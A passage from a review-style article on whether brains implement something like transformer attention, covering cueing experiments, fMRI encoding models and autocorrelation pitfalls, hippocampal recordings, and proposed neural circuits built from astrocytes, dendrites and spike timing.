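In another experiment, units in the attention pathway signalled which side of an edge an object was on, as some neurons in visual cortex do. The network also learned to look at an arrow and then at the digit it pointed to, although the training signal specified only the digit.

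No transformer in this section has reproduced such a range of effects, but some of the effects are stronger evidence than others. Salehi and colleagues trained the network directly to find odd items and to avoid returning to digits it had already attended to, so its success on these tasks shows only that it can learn them. Higher gain with unchanged tuning is less surprising than it looks, because the design multiplies features by attention maps. The team also reports an analogue of inattentional blindness, because a misleading cue raised the smallest rotation the network could detect from 8.2° to 10.1°. That is closer to the slower responses Posner found after a misleading arrow than to people failing to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

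The network also has no equivalent of eye movements, and part of its training relied on exact outlines of objects, which no infant receives. The results don't show that a transformer would fail the same tests.

Tugsbayar et al. (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, isolate the effect of feedback more cleanly. They compared networks that differed only in how later areas changed the gain of earlier ones, and trained them on tasks that combine sight and sound. Networks with connections modelled on the human brain developed a flexible bias towards vision, similar to the one people show. The feedback also modestly improved learning and robustness. The journal *eLife*, which published the study, rated the evidence as solid but found only partial support for the broader claim that such a framework can predict behaviour in general. The study reproduces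 a preference for one sense over another, which is a narrower effect than selecting a place or an object.

### Cueing effects without an attention mechanism

A network can also behave as if it attends without any built-in attention. Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2024), in *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, trained an ordinary convolutional network, with no attention mechanism or feedback, to detect targets in images that also contained cues. The network detected targets more accurately at cued places, much as people do in versions of Posner's task. Making it smaller did not change the size of the effect, so a shortage of resources is an unlikely explanation.

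The effect arises because the cue is informative. Suppose a target appears on half of all trials, and when it does, it is at the cued place 80% of the time and at one other place 20% of the time. To be right as often as possible, an observer should multiply the evidence from each place by these probabilities and add the results. Let the evidence be 3 at the target's place, meaning that what the observer sees there is three times as likely with a target as without, and 0.5 at the other place. After a correct cue, the total is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the observer should answer that a target is present. After a misleading cue, the image at the target's place is just as clear, but the total is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, so the observer can only guess.

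Any system that learns to be accurate will tend to approximate this calculation, whether it uses transformer attention, recurrent gating or fixed convolutional filters. So a cueing effect in a vision transformer would not show that it attends as people do. For the same reason, the changes Salehi and colleagues measured inside the network are stronger evidence for their mechanism than their cueing results are.

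The reaction times Posner measured in people are, on their own, also compatible with a brain that processes the cued and uncued places equally well and only weights the evidence when it decides. Recordings rule out the simplest version of that account, because V4 neurons respond differently depending on where a monkey attends.

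## Does brain activity follow a network's attention weights during language?

Monkeys can't follow a story, so researchers can't study language comprehension by recording from neurons in a monkey's V4. They mostly scan people with functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow across small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. To compare the scans with a language model, they often build an encoding model, the kind of regression that Puffay and colleagues used on attended and ignored conversations.

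### How an encoding model works

Suppose several people listen to a story in a scanner. Researchers then take five steps:

1. They record the activity of each voxel about every two seconds.
2. They give a language model the transcript and save the vector it computes for each word, often from a single layer.
3. They line up the two in time. Each scan covers several words, so they add up or average the vectors of those words, or keep only the last one. They also allow for a delay of a few seconds, because blood flow responds slowly.
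4. They use part of the data to fit a regression that predicts each voxel's activity from the numbers in the vectors.
5. They predict the activity in the rest of the data and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

The predicted activity of a voxel at time t is

ŷ(t) = Σⱼ bⱼ xⱼ(t)

where the xⱼ are the numbers in the network's vector and the bⱼ are coefficients that the regression has to find. There can be more coefficients than data. GPT-2 XL, a large version of GPT-2, has 1,600 numbers in each layer's vector, while one widely used experiment has only 384 sentences. An ordinary regression could fit all 384 responses perfectly and still predict new ones badly. Most researchers therefore choose the coefficients that minimise

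Σₜ (y(t) − ŷ(t))² + λ Σⱼ bⱼ²

where y(t) is the recorded activity. The second term penalises large coefficients, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The last step is a fair test only if the held-out data are independent of the data used to fit the regression. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later (temporal autocorrelation). If researchers shuffle the scans and hold out a random tenth of them, most of the held-out scans come right before or after one used to fit the regression.

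Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, measured how much this matters. They reanalysed the three datasets behind an influential 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, which found that transformers trained to predict the next word match the brain best. For comparison, Hadidi and colleagues built a model with no information about the words. It assigns similar features to moments close together in time, and unrelated features to different passages, sentences or stories.

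With shuffled data, this model predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better, in all three datasets. When the team held out whole passages, sentences or stories, its score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero. Shuffling also changed which GPT-2 XL layers best predicted brain activity in people reading short passages, from the middle layers to the early and late ones.

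Most of the field avoids this mistake. Of 28 studies that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed with other datasets, only one had shuffled its data.

### What a good score leaves open

Even a fair score provides little evidence about attention in particular. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* notes that earlier research had found that vectors from GPT-2 XL's final layer predict brain activity better than fixed word vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. But the final vector reflects the word's own meaning, its position and the feed-forward layers' computations as well as attention, and the regression can draw on any of these. Recurrent networks also produce vectors that depend on context, without transformer attention.

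Hadidi and colleagues found that transformers did not consistently predict brain activity better than recurrent networks in the three datasets. They then tried much simpler features, such as the position of a word or sentence and the number of words in each sentence or scan. For the short passages, they added fixed word vectors. The table shows what share of the variation explained by GPT-2 XL was also explained by the simpler models.

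| Dataset | Model of time only, shuffled data | Simple features, unshuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people reading short passages (fMRI) | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| 5 people reading sentences (electrodes) | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| 5 people listening to stories (fMRI) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Adding GPT-2 XL to the simple features significantly improved the predictions in only 3.4% of voxels in the first dataset, 4.7% of electrodes in the second and none of the brain regions in the third.

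Position and word count also accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL explained. This undermines an argument by Schrimpf and colleagues, who found that untrained transformers predict brain activity surprisingly well and took this as a sign that the design itself, which includes attention, may be brain-like.

These datasets are small, and noisy data can put large models at a disadvantage. The effect of position may also partly reflect comprehension, because in the sentence dataset activity at many electrodes builds up as people construct the meaning. The reanalysis therefore leaves open whether brains do anything like transformer attention, but a high score on these datasets is not evidence that they do.

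### Attention weights and single heads

Lamarre, Chen and Deniz isolated attention by using attention weights from GPT-2 and BERT as the features in their analysis of fMRI data from six people reading stories in English. The weights show which words a head draws on but not what those words mean, because they leave out the value vectors.

The weights predicted activity in much of the frontal and temporal cortex, including Broca's area, a region long associated with language. They did better than fixed word vectors in most of these areas, and better than the networks' contextual vectors in some parts. The middle layers gave the best predictions.

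Attention weights carry information related to brain activity, but some of that information may simply be a word's position in the text. At the first word, a GPT-2 head has to give that word a weight of 1 because there is nothing else to attend to. Later it can spread its attention over hundreds of words. Hadidi and colleagues found that position alone predicts brain activity well. Lamarre and colleagues controlled for low-level sensory features, but this may not remove the effect of position. Attention weights from an untrained network would be a useful comparison, since they also vary with position but reflect nothing learned about language.

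Other researchers have used the output of each attention head in BERT to predict fMRI from 63 people who had listened to about 13 minutes of stories. They held out continuous stretches of each story for testing. Together, the outputs of the 144 heads predicted brain activity roughly as well as the network's full vectors did. In the earlier layers, the head outputs explained more of the activity that the full vectors missed than vice versa.

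The same researchers then examined how much each head contributed to the predictions for each part of the language areas. Two patterns accounted for 92% of the variation. One was correlated with *look-back distance*, which is how many tokens back a head attends on average (r = 0.65). Areas in the prefrontal cortex and the left anterior temporal lobe drew more on heads that attend further back. A quarter of the heads had an average distance of more than 30 tokens, which is often enough to reach earlier sentences.

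As a control, the researchers randomly regrouped the features within each layer into artificial heads. The strongest correlation with look-back distance fell to 0.26, so the result depends on how training had grouped the features into heads.

But a head that attends to words further back also tends to have an output that changes more slowly. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the last n words, and the values of successive words are unrelated. Two successive averages share n − 1 words, so their correlation is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.67 for 3 words and 0.97 for 30. A brain area with slow activity would match the 30-word head better, whether the area compares queries with keys or just has a response to each word that fades over time. This is a serious possibility because the heads' outputs were considerably more autocorrelated than the full vectors. Researchers could separate the two explanations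 by comparing heads whose outputs change equally slowly but that attend to different words.

Tikochinski and colleagues favour a gradual process. In fMRI data from 219 people listening to stories, language models predicted brain activity well only when their context was limited to a few dozen words. The team built an alternative model that combines recent words with a running summary of what came before.

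Researchers can also decide in advance what a head should attend to. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks for speech* defined patterns of attention to the same speech sound, to previous sounds, to the same syllable and to previous syllables. It used them to examine the attention weights of HuBERT, a speech network, and to test whether particular kinds of attention explain how well the network predicts brain responses. Defining the patterns first makes it harder to pick whichever head happens to fit.

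### Neurons in the hippocampus

An fMRI scan combines the activity of huge numbers of neurons over several seconds, so it cannot show how one word changes a neuron's response to the next. The most detailed evidence on this comes from the hippocampus, and models of hippocampal memory already resemble transformer attention. Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues recorded 356 hippocampal neurons in ten people with epilepsy, who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures (*Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, 2026). Each person heard the same 47 minutes (7,346 words) of stories from the Moth Radio Hour.

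The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2026. A 2025 preprint had a bolder title, *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, which echoed the title of the transformer paper.

Katlowitz and colleagues took their hypothesis from self-attention. They proposed that the response to a word combines its usual meaning with the meanings of nearby words, so that "bulb" shifts in one direction after "light" and in another after "tulip". If each earlier word has its own weight, and leaving out the step that turns vectors into firing rates, the idea is

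cₜ = eₜ + a₁eₜ₋₁ + a₂eₜ₋₂ + …

Here eₜ is a fixed vector for the current word, eₜ₋₁ is the vector for the word before it, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights.

The neurons' responses reflected earlier words as well as the current one, and the weights resembled how GPT-2 weights context. The correlation between the two averaged 0.23 across words and was significant for 16% of the words when tested individually. The neurons also encoded a word's position in its clause, partly with codes like those some transformers use, although a signal that rose or fell over the clause explained only 1.5% of the variation in their activity.

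A correlation of 0.23 means that the two sets of weights share about 5% of their variation. Using the GPT-2 layer and context length that matched best probably made this figure a little too high, while noise in the recordings could have lowered it by hiding part of a real match. If the study used the usual 5% threshold, about 5% of words would pass by chance. The 16% that passed is more than that, but most words showed no detectable match.

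Katlowitz and colleagues inferred the GPT-2 weights in this comparison with the same procedure they had used on the neurons, so these are not the attention weights in the model's heads. GPT-2 has many heads that attend to different words, so no single attention weight measures how much one word affects another. The procedure avoids this problem by giving one number for each earlier word, in both the brain and the model.

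However, these numbers measure an earlier word's total influence, including anything the feed-forward layers contribute, and researchers could infer the same kind of weights from a recurrent network. The correlation is therefore evidence that similar words influence the neurons and GPT-2, but it does not show that the neurons compare queries with keys.

### Neighbouring words resemble each other

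In January 2026, the neuroscientist Nastase reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews*. Nastase praised the data and generally believed the results, but summed up the main reaction as "Convince me this isn't just temporal autocorrelation." The concern is more about language than about the neurons' own slow changes. Stories stay on a topic, so nearby words tend to be similar, and researchers can mistake this similarity for an effect of context.

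Suppose a neuron responds only to the meaning of the current word, the meanings of neighbouring words correlate at 0.5, and the word vectors measure meaning with as much noise as signal. A regression of the neuron's activity on the vectors of the current and previous words then gives them weights of 0.47 and 0.13. The previous word seems to matter even though the neuron does not respond to it, because its vector helps to correct the noisy measurement of the current word.

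The next word would seem to matter just as much if it replaced the previous word in the regression. Katlowitz and colleagues did find that responses were related to both past and upcoming words. They linked their results to prediction of the next word, but Nastase points out that this finding could also reflect autocorrelation.

The correlation with GPT-2 is harder to explain in this way, and Nastase agrees that it makes the result more interesting. But the team applied the same procedure to the neurons and GPT-2, using the same stories. If the procedure gives too much weight to earlier words that resemble the current one, it could do so for both. The two sets of weights could then correlate even if the neurons and GPT-2 used context quite differently.

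Nastase asks for several controls:

- **A stricter test of chance.** The team estimated what chance would produce by shuffling individual words, which destroys the resemblance between neighbours. The real data could beat the shuffled data for that reason alone. Researchers can instead shuffle whole blocks of words, or shift the entire sequence in time and move the end to the beginning.
- **Continuous held-out data.** The regression should never train on words right next to those it has to predict. The safest method is to hold out an entire story.
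- **Scores on new data.** The team fitted its final regression to the whole dataset, so it will have fitted some of the noise. Nastase asks how well it predicts activity it has not seen.
- **A direct correction.** If possible, the team should measure the autocorrelation and remove its effect in the main analysis.

The first three would rule out accidental matches between slowly changing signals, and the third would also detect overfitting. None of them would fully rule out the problem in the example, because that neuron really does follow the story, and the previous word's vector would improve predictions for new stories too. A direct correction comes closer to ruling it out. Another option is to run the whole procedure on simulated neurons that respond only to the current word and measure how much of the correlation with GPT-2 remains.

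The later version of the paper has a more modest title, without "attention" or "semantic". Nastase had suggested replacing "semantic" with "linguistic", because a word's position in a clause has little to do with its meaning. Nastase had also advised caution about calling what the hippocampus does "attention". Katlowitz and colleagues now also warn that autocorrelation in language and in neural data can produce false positives.

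They report a robustness check on a fifth of the test data, in which the effect of earlier words was no longer significant. They attribute this to the smaller dataset, which is plausible. With that little data, the margin of error is about 2.2 (√5) times larger, so a real effect that was 3 standard errors from zero would typically be only 1.3 from zero. The check therefore doesn't confirm the effect, but it is at most weak evidence against it.

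### Who did what to whom

Stories make it hard to separate the effect of a sentence's structure from the effect of its words. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki therefore wrote 108 sentences for *When word order matters* (2025). The sentences form six sets of 18, and those in the same set share many words. One set includes "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment" (both quoted in Dolan's *Human brains track who did what to whom in ways AI language models don't*, 2026). Thirty people read each sentence, usually four times, in a high-resolution fMRI scanner.

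The team did not use an encoding model. For every pair of sentences, they measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a computer model's two representations were. They then correlated these similarities across pairs. They compared four kinds of model:

- an average of fixed word vectors, which ignores word order
- the sentence vectors of five transformers, with the results averaged
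- a graph that links the concepts in each sentence by their roles
- a hybrid that labels words by role, such as the person acting or the thing acted on, and then compares the word vectors role by role

Across all 5,778 pairs, every model's similarities correlated positively with the brain's, and the transformers did no better than the average of word vectors. The sentences in most of these pairs have few words in common, so a model can tell them apart by vocabulary. The 918 pairs whose sentences come from the same set are a harder test. The table also shows how well each model matched several hundred other people's ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning.

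| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

A negative correlation means that sentences a model represents as more alike tended to produce less similar brain activity. The average of word vectors did worst because it represents sentences with swapped roles almost identically. The transformers were more sensitive to the swaps, but less so than the brain.

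*eLife* rated the evidence as solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled. The difference between the hybrid and the transformers was clearly significant, although even the hybrid's correlation was very low, partly because fMRI is noisy. Any two long sentences produced similar brain activity, whatever their meaning, but Fodor and colleagues found much the same results after controlling for this.

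The transformers matched people's ratings almost as well as the hybrid did, so their vectors contain a good deal of information about meaning. Dolan explains that the hybrid itself uses a transformer, GPT-4, to label the roles. A transformer can therefore work out who did what to whom, and Fodor and colleagues accept that individual features in its vectors probably represent sentence structure.

Such features could have little effect on the overall similarity of two vectors. Suppose a sentence vector has 100 numbers, each 1 or −1, and 10 of them record the roles. If two sentences with swapped roles differ in all 10 and agree in the other 90, their similarity is still (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. A later layer could use those 10 numbers to tell the sentences apart perfectly.

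The study therefore shows that brains and transformers organise sentence meanings differently, but not where in the network the difference arises. Fodor and colleagues examined the transformer Llama 3 layer by layer. Its first two layers correlated strongly negatively with brain activity. The next two correlated slightly positively, close to the hybrid's result, and all the later layers correlated negatively again. Every layer uses attention, so the presence of attention alone cannot explain the mismatch.

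## Could neurons carry out the computation of transformer attention?

No recording has yet shown neurons comparing a query with keys. Looking for that comparison makes sense only if neurons could make it, so several researchers have designed circuits that would, using cells and connections found in the brain. Such a circuit must do four things:

1. **Store** the keys and values of earlier items, such as the words a listener has already heard.
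2. **Compare** each key with the current query.
3. **Normalize** the scores, so that they become shares of a whole.
4. **Weight** each value by its share and add up the results.

### The multiplication problem

The signal that passes through a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, depends on the sending neuron's activity times the synapse's strength. If two neurons fire at rates of 1 and 2 through synapses with strengths of 3 and 1, the receiving neuron gets 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. This is a dot product, but one side, the synaptic strengths, usually changes slowly, through learning. In transformer attention, both sides, the query and the key, change with every word. Synapses that take minutes to change can't hold the key of a word someone heard a second ago.

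A simple neuron adds its inputs, so it cannot multiply a query by a key when both arrive as activity. For example, a query of 1 and a key of 5 have the same sum as a query of 3 and a key of 3, but the products are 5 and 9. Multiplying the values by the attention weights poses the same problem, because the weights are also new for every word.

*Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads*, a November 2026 paper by Fabrizia Garavaglia and Marco Giunti, calls the missing component an "output-weight" connection, in which the output of one part of a network sets the weight that another part applies to its input. Brains have at least three candidates for this. Some synapses may change strength within a second or so, some dendrites (a neuron's input branches) multiply the signals they receive, and some cells adjust the synapses between other cells.

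Softmax is another difficulty because it needs information from many times and places at once, including the attention scores of words that arrived seconds apart (Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov, 2023, *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*).

### Linear attention as fast-changing synapses

Linear attention, a variant that machine-learning researchers developed to save computation, avoids much of this. It replaces the similarity that softmax uses, e^(k·q), with φ(k)·φ(q), where φ is a function that turns a vector into another list of numbers, usually positive. The output is then

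Σᵢ vᵢ (φ(kᵢ)·φ(q)) / Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)·φ(q)

Since φ(q) is the same in every term, the network can add up everything else before the query arrives. It needs only a matrix H and a vector g, which it updates with each word:

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + vₜ φ(kₜ)ᵀ

gₜ = gₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)

When a query comes, the output is Hφ(q) divided by g·φ(q). Here is an example with two words, whose values are single numbers:

| | φ(k) | Value | H after the update | g after the update |
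|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | (3, 1) | 9 | (27, 9) | (3, 1) |
| Second word | (1, 2) | 3 | (30, 15) | (4, 3) |

If φ(q) is (3, 1), then Hφ(q) is 30 × 3 + 15 × 1 = 105, g·φ(q) is 4 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 15, and the output is 105/15 = 7. Calculating the output from the separate words gives the same answer. Their similarities to the query are 10 and 5, so their weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the weighted sum of their values is 9 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 7.

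In a brain, H could be a set of synapses. Each synapse would strengthen by the product of the activities of the two neurons it connects. This is a simple form of Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. As in the memory models without softmax, the same synapses would store the words, compare them with the query and weight their values.

This memory is less selective than softmax attention, which would turn the same scores of 10 and 5 into weights of 99% and 1%. The synapses would also have to update within about 0.4 seconds, since the stories in Katlowitz and colleagues' study had about one word in that time. Afterwards, the synaptic changes would have to fade or be reset, or old conversations would keep contributing to new ones.

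### Astrocytes that divide

Kozachkov and colleagues build such a circuit from neurons and astrocytes, brain cells that wrap around synapses and can strengthen or weaken them. One human astrocyte can cover between 270,000 and 2 million synapses. The circuit alternates between two phases:

- **Writing.** Words arrive one at a time. Synapses between two groups of neurons build up H by Hebbian learning, while connections from the neurons to the astrocyte build up g.
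- **Reading.** The synapses stop changing and a query passes through them. The astrocyte responds in proportion to g·φ(q) and weakens all the synapses by that factor, which performs the division.

A chemical such as acetylcholine, released across the region, could switch the circuit from one phase to the other.

This is linear attention, but with the right φ it comes close to softmax attention. Each neuron in the first group takes a random weighted sum of its inputs and responds with the exponential of that sum, scaled down for vectors of large magnitude. Multiplying one neuron's responses to the key and the query gives a poor estimate of e^(k·q), but averaging these products over many neurons gives a good one. In simulations, the circuit's output was very similar to a transformer's once this group had 5 to 10 times as many neurons as there were numbers in each token's vector. The team also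 tested the circuit on 200 words of text, using learned weights from the language model ALBERT. With enough neurons, the astrocyte's signal closely followed the totals by which softmax divides.

In theory, the circuit therefore meets all four requirements. Some of its parts are also realistic. Astrocytes can respond to neurons within a few hundred milliseconds, and researchers have seen astrocytes in the hypothalamus scale the synapses around them by a common factor. But the circuit needs the connections from neurons to astrocytes to change at the pace of speech, and nobody has observed them change in less than a second. Kozachkov and colleagues suggest that current imaging may be too limited to detect such fast changes.

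The two phases are another problem. As described, the circuit writes every word before it reads any, so each word has to arrive twice, but a listener hears it only once. The brain would have to replay the sentence or switch between phases at every word.

Kozachkov and colleagues propose an experiment to test their hypothesis. Researchers would train an animal and a transformer on the same memory task, such as keeping track of position while moving, and measure how similar their internal activity is. They would then silence astrocytes in the animal's hippocampus. If the similarity did not change, that would count against the hypothesis. If it fell, the result would be harder to interpret, because astrocytes also regulate blood flow and support neurons in many other ways. Researchers still lack a good way to silence astrocytes selectively and reversibly.

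Even a clear negative result would not rule out the rest of the circuit. Kozachkov and colleagues show that an inhibitory neuron could do the division instead, although researchers disagree about whether that type of inhibition really divides. *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2025) presents a later model that gives astrocytes a larger role. In one setting, the model settles into states that approximate the output of self-attention, and other settings move it smoothly towards a Hopfield-type memory.

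### Matching the timing of spikes

A transformer compares many queries with many keys at once. If a bundle of axons, the fibres that carry neurons' output, delivers a key to many groups of neurons, each group receives a different version of the key because its synapses are different. *Short-term Hebbian learning can implement transformer-like attention* (Ellwood, 2024) describes a model that avoids this problem by representing queries and keys as patterns of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. The timing of a spike is the same for every receiver, however strong the synapse.

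The comparison takes place inside a single pyramidal neuron:

1. The neuron fires in a pattern that represents the query, while each incoming axon carries a pattern that represents a key. The neuron's own spikes also travel back into its dendrites. When a spike from an axon arrives just before one of these, ideally about 7 milliseconds before, calcium flows into the synapse.
2. Synapses that collect enough calcium become about eight times stronger for a few seconds.
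3. The same axons now carry the values. Only a strengthened synapse can make the neuron fire by itself, so the neuron repeats the value that belongs to the matching key.

The calcium signal works much like a dot product between the two spike patterns. The neuron uses a fixed threshold instead of a softmax, so sometimes no key is selected and sometimes several are. A softmax would require each synapse to be sensitive to the total across all the others.

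Ellwood simulated a neuron with 150 incoming axons, one of which matched the query while the others fired at random. The threshold was high enough to exclude all 149 random axons in 90% of trials. The matching axon crossed it 45% of the time when the comparison lasted half a second, 82% at one second and 98% at two. That is slow for speech, because several more words would arrive before a reliable match. Ellwood also expects matching to become difficult or impossible with thousands of independent axons.

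The eightfold strengthening is the weakest part of the proposal. Ellwood knows of no experiment that has found an increase this fast and large that depends on the receiving neuron's activity. Synapses can briefly strengthen this much, but the effect seems to arise in the sending neuron, so it could not depend on whether the two patterns matched. The model also has no storage for earlier words, so the axons carrying their keys would have to repeat them every time a new query arrived, in step with the query.

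### Multiplying in dendrites

Granier and Senn (2025), in *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, leave the synapses alone and let dendrites multiply. Their circuit links the cortex with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with every cortical area. It has two kinds of pyramidal cell, both with one set of dendrites near the cell body and another near the surface of the cortex:

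- **Superficial cells** receive the query on the lower dendrites and a key on the upper ones. They multiply the two number by number.
- **Deep cells** receive the value on the lower dendrites and the summed output of the superficial cells on the upper ones. They multiply the value by this sum, which is the dot product of query and key.

Experiments give some support to both halves of this arrangement. Input to the upper dendrites of deep pyramidal cells multiplies their response to other input, and superficial cells control the gain of deep ones. In Granier and Senn's model, inhibitory neurons normalize by dividing by the pooled activity of the superficial cells, much as in the normalization model of visual cortex. Other deep cells then add up the weighted values and send the result to the thalamus. Granier and Senn choose linear attention because softmax would require pooling signals inside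 the dendrites of many deep cells, which looks much harder.

The circuit needs n² microcolumns (vertical groups of about 100 neurons) to process n tokens at once, because each query needs its own copy of every key. Granier and Senn point out that the area of mouse cortex that handles the whiskers has 33 larger columns, each with room for about 33 microcolumns. That is enough for a single attention head with 33 tokens. But a head with 1,000 tokens would need a million microcolumns and 100 million neurons, about ten times as many as the whole mouse cortex contains.

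A listener might not need so many microcolumns, because words arrive one at a time and only the latest needs a query. Their number would then grow with n rather than n². Granier and Senn mention another option, which is to add up the products of keys and values once and reuse the sum for every query. This sum is the matrix H again, and it would require the fast-changing memory that the dendrites had made unnecessary.

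It is also unclear how the thalamus comes to hold earlier words. Granier and Senn suggest that it does so through waves of activity that travel through it, with help from the hippocampus for the more distant past.

### A compressed record of the past

The *time-local transformer*, which Dickson, Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Time-Local Transformer*, deals with this storage problem. It receives one token at a time and keeps no list of earlier ones. Each number in the token's vector goes to a set of units whose activity fades at different rates:

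Fₜ = e^(−s) Fₜ₋₁ + fₜ

Here fₜ is the new number and s sets how quickly the unit's trace of it fades. A second set of units combines these traces so that each unit responds most strongly to input from a certain number of tokens ago, such as 1, 2, 4 or 8. Ten of these units reach back 512 tokens, and each additional unit doubles the reach. Units for the distant past respond to a wider stretch of time, so the record is less precise further back. Time cells in the hippocampus, which fire at particular delays after an event, behave similarly.

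The network computes a query from the current token, and keys and values from both the current token and this record. It then applies the ordinary softmax equation, without a neural mechanism for the multiplication, normalization or weighting. The network could provide the storage for one of the other circuits.

Dickson and colleagues trained small versions of the network on about 2.45 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Next-word predictions improved as the record grew to about ten units, then levelled off or got worse. The network did better than one with a simple recurrent memory. With up to six units, it did about as well as ordinary attention to the same number of recent tokens. Beyond six, adding a unit to the record helped more than letting attention cover one more token.

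These results show that attention can work on a compressed past, but it no longer selects from individual words. A unit for 256 tokens ago mixes many neighbouring words, so retrieving exactly one of them would be difficult. That may make the network a more realistic model of the brain, if the brain keeps a running summary of a story as Tikochinski and colleagues propose.

### Attention in the layers of the cortex

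König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, start from the anatomy of the cortex, a sheet with six layers of cells, numbered from the surface down and wired in a similar way in most areas. A hypercolumn is a small patch of this sheet, which in visual cortex handles one part of the scene. In their March preprint, they treated the column itself as the token. In the journal version, published in October, the token is the hypercolumn's current pattern of activity, and the wiring inside the hypercolumn is the transformer block that updates it. The new version makes more sense, because a token's vector changes as it moves through a transformer, while the transformer's weights stay fixed.

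The mapping goes as follows:

- **Values** come from the thalamus to layer 4 and then go up to layers 2 and 3.
- **Queries** are feedback from higher areas, which arrives in layer 1 and carries goals and expectations.
- **Keys** are signals that neighbouring hypercolumns send sideways through layers 2, 3 and 5.

Dendrites detect when a query and a key coincide. Inhibitory neurons then make the matches compete, and the result changes the gain on the values. Different groups of neurons in the same hypercolumn act as different attention heads.

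It is unclear whether this account reproduces the averaging in transformer attention. In a transformer, each key comes from the same token as the value it controls, but here the keys come from the neighbours and the values come from the hypercolumn's own thalamic input. König and Negrello say that each hypercolumn draws on its neighbours' activity, but if this context only modulates the gain on its own input, the hypercolumn is not averaging values from elsewhere.

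König and Negrello do not claim that the cortex computes the transformer's equations. They drop several of its features:

- The cortex needs no explicit table of attention weights and no exact softmax.
- Activity can circulate and change repeatedly, with feedback arriving throughout, where a transformer makes a single pass.
- The thalamus may supply only 10–15% of the synapses on the neurons that receive its input, so context can matter more than the input itself.
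- In early sensory areas, learned connections may already contain most of the query-key matching.

The last of these changes the proposal the most. Suppose connections in visual cortex link neurons that prefer edges likely to form a continuous contour. The cortex would not have to calculate that match each time, but any ordinary neural network also has matches built into slowly changing synapses. The proposal differs from an ordinary network only where current goals and activity still change the match.

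It does make predictions that experimenters could test:

- Neurons in one hypercolumn should respond alike to simple stimuli but differ more when the scene or task is complex.
- Changes in context should affect gain in layers 2, 3 and 5 more than in layer 4.
- Signals of a match in the dendrites should come first, then competition through inhibition, then a change in how well the values get through.

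The first two would be weak evidence, because many theories predict that context acts through feedback and sideways connections. The order of events is a more specific prediction.

König and Negrello also suggest the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and must notice when the rule changes without warning. The cards stay the same when the rule changes, so the task separates the rule (the query) from the features of the cards (the keys) and the chosen object or response (the value). Disrupting feedback should make it hard to switch rules. Disrupting sideways connections should impair matching in someone who still knows the rule, and disrupting the upward path should stop the chosen response from getting through. Before such an experiment, they want a working model with spiking neurons that predicts more than a generic recurrent network would,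 but they have not yet built one.

Garavaglia and Giunti look for attention heads in the temporal lobe's language areas. In their circuit, inhibitory neurons representing keys contact the axon endings of neurons representing queries and adjust how much signal gets through. Such contacts exist, but their documented effect is to reduce transmission, so a good match between key and query would have to reduce the inhibition. The values instead prompt dendrites to grow new spines, small bumps where synapses can form. Garavaglia and Giunti leave open whether spines can grow fast enough for language, and how neurons would do the job of softmax.

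They also predict that more axons run from the temporal to the frontal language areas than the other way. This follows from placing all the attention heads in the temporal areas and the rest of the transformer in the frontal ones, because every layer then sends signals from temporal to frontal areas, and all but the last send signals back. With 12 layers, there would be 12 sets of connections from temporal to frontal areas and 11 back, a difference of about 9%. This prediction would be a poor test, since a brain has no obvious number of layers to use in the calculation and an imbalance could have many other causes.

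### Possible, but is it there?

The designs divide up the work like this:

| Proposal | Stores earlier items in | Multiplies by means of | Normalizes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozachkov and colleagues | Fast-changing synapses | The same synapses | Astrocytes, approximating softmax |
| Ellwood | Not explained | Spike timing and brief strengthening | A threshold |
| Granier and Senn | Thalamic activity, in a way still unknown | Dendrites | Inhibition, as in linear attention |
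| Dickson and colleagues | A compressed timeline | Not explained | Ordinary softmax |
| König and Negrello | Circulating activity | Dendrites, partly replaced by learned wiring | Inhibition, approximately |
| Garavaglia and Giunti | A separate column for each token | Cells that adjust synapses | Not explained |

Together, these designs make it hard to argue that neural tissue could not carry out something close to transformer attention. This is a modest conclusion, because a large enough network of simple neurons can approximate almost any calculation. The designs are more useful because they include specific parts that researchers can look for in the brain.

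None of these papers reports a new experiment on a brain, and there is no direct evidence for any of the complete circuits they propose. There is evidence only for separate parts, such as dendrites that multiply signals, inhibition that divides them, and cells that mark the passage of time. Neuroscientists had other explanations for all of these parts before anyone compared them with a transformer. Nobody has found the new mechanisms that some designs need, such as astrocyte connections that change in under a second or synapses that suddenly become eight times stronger.

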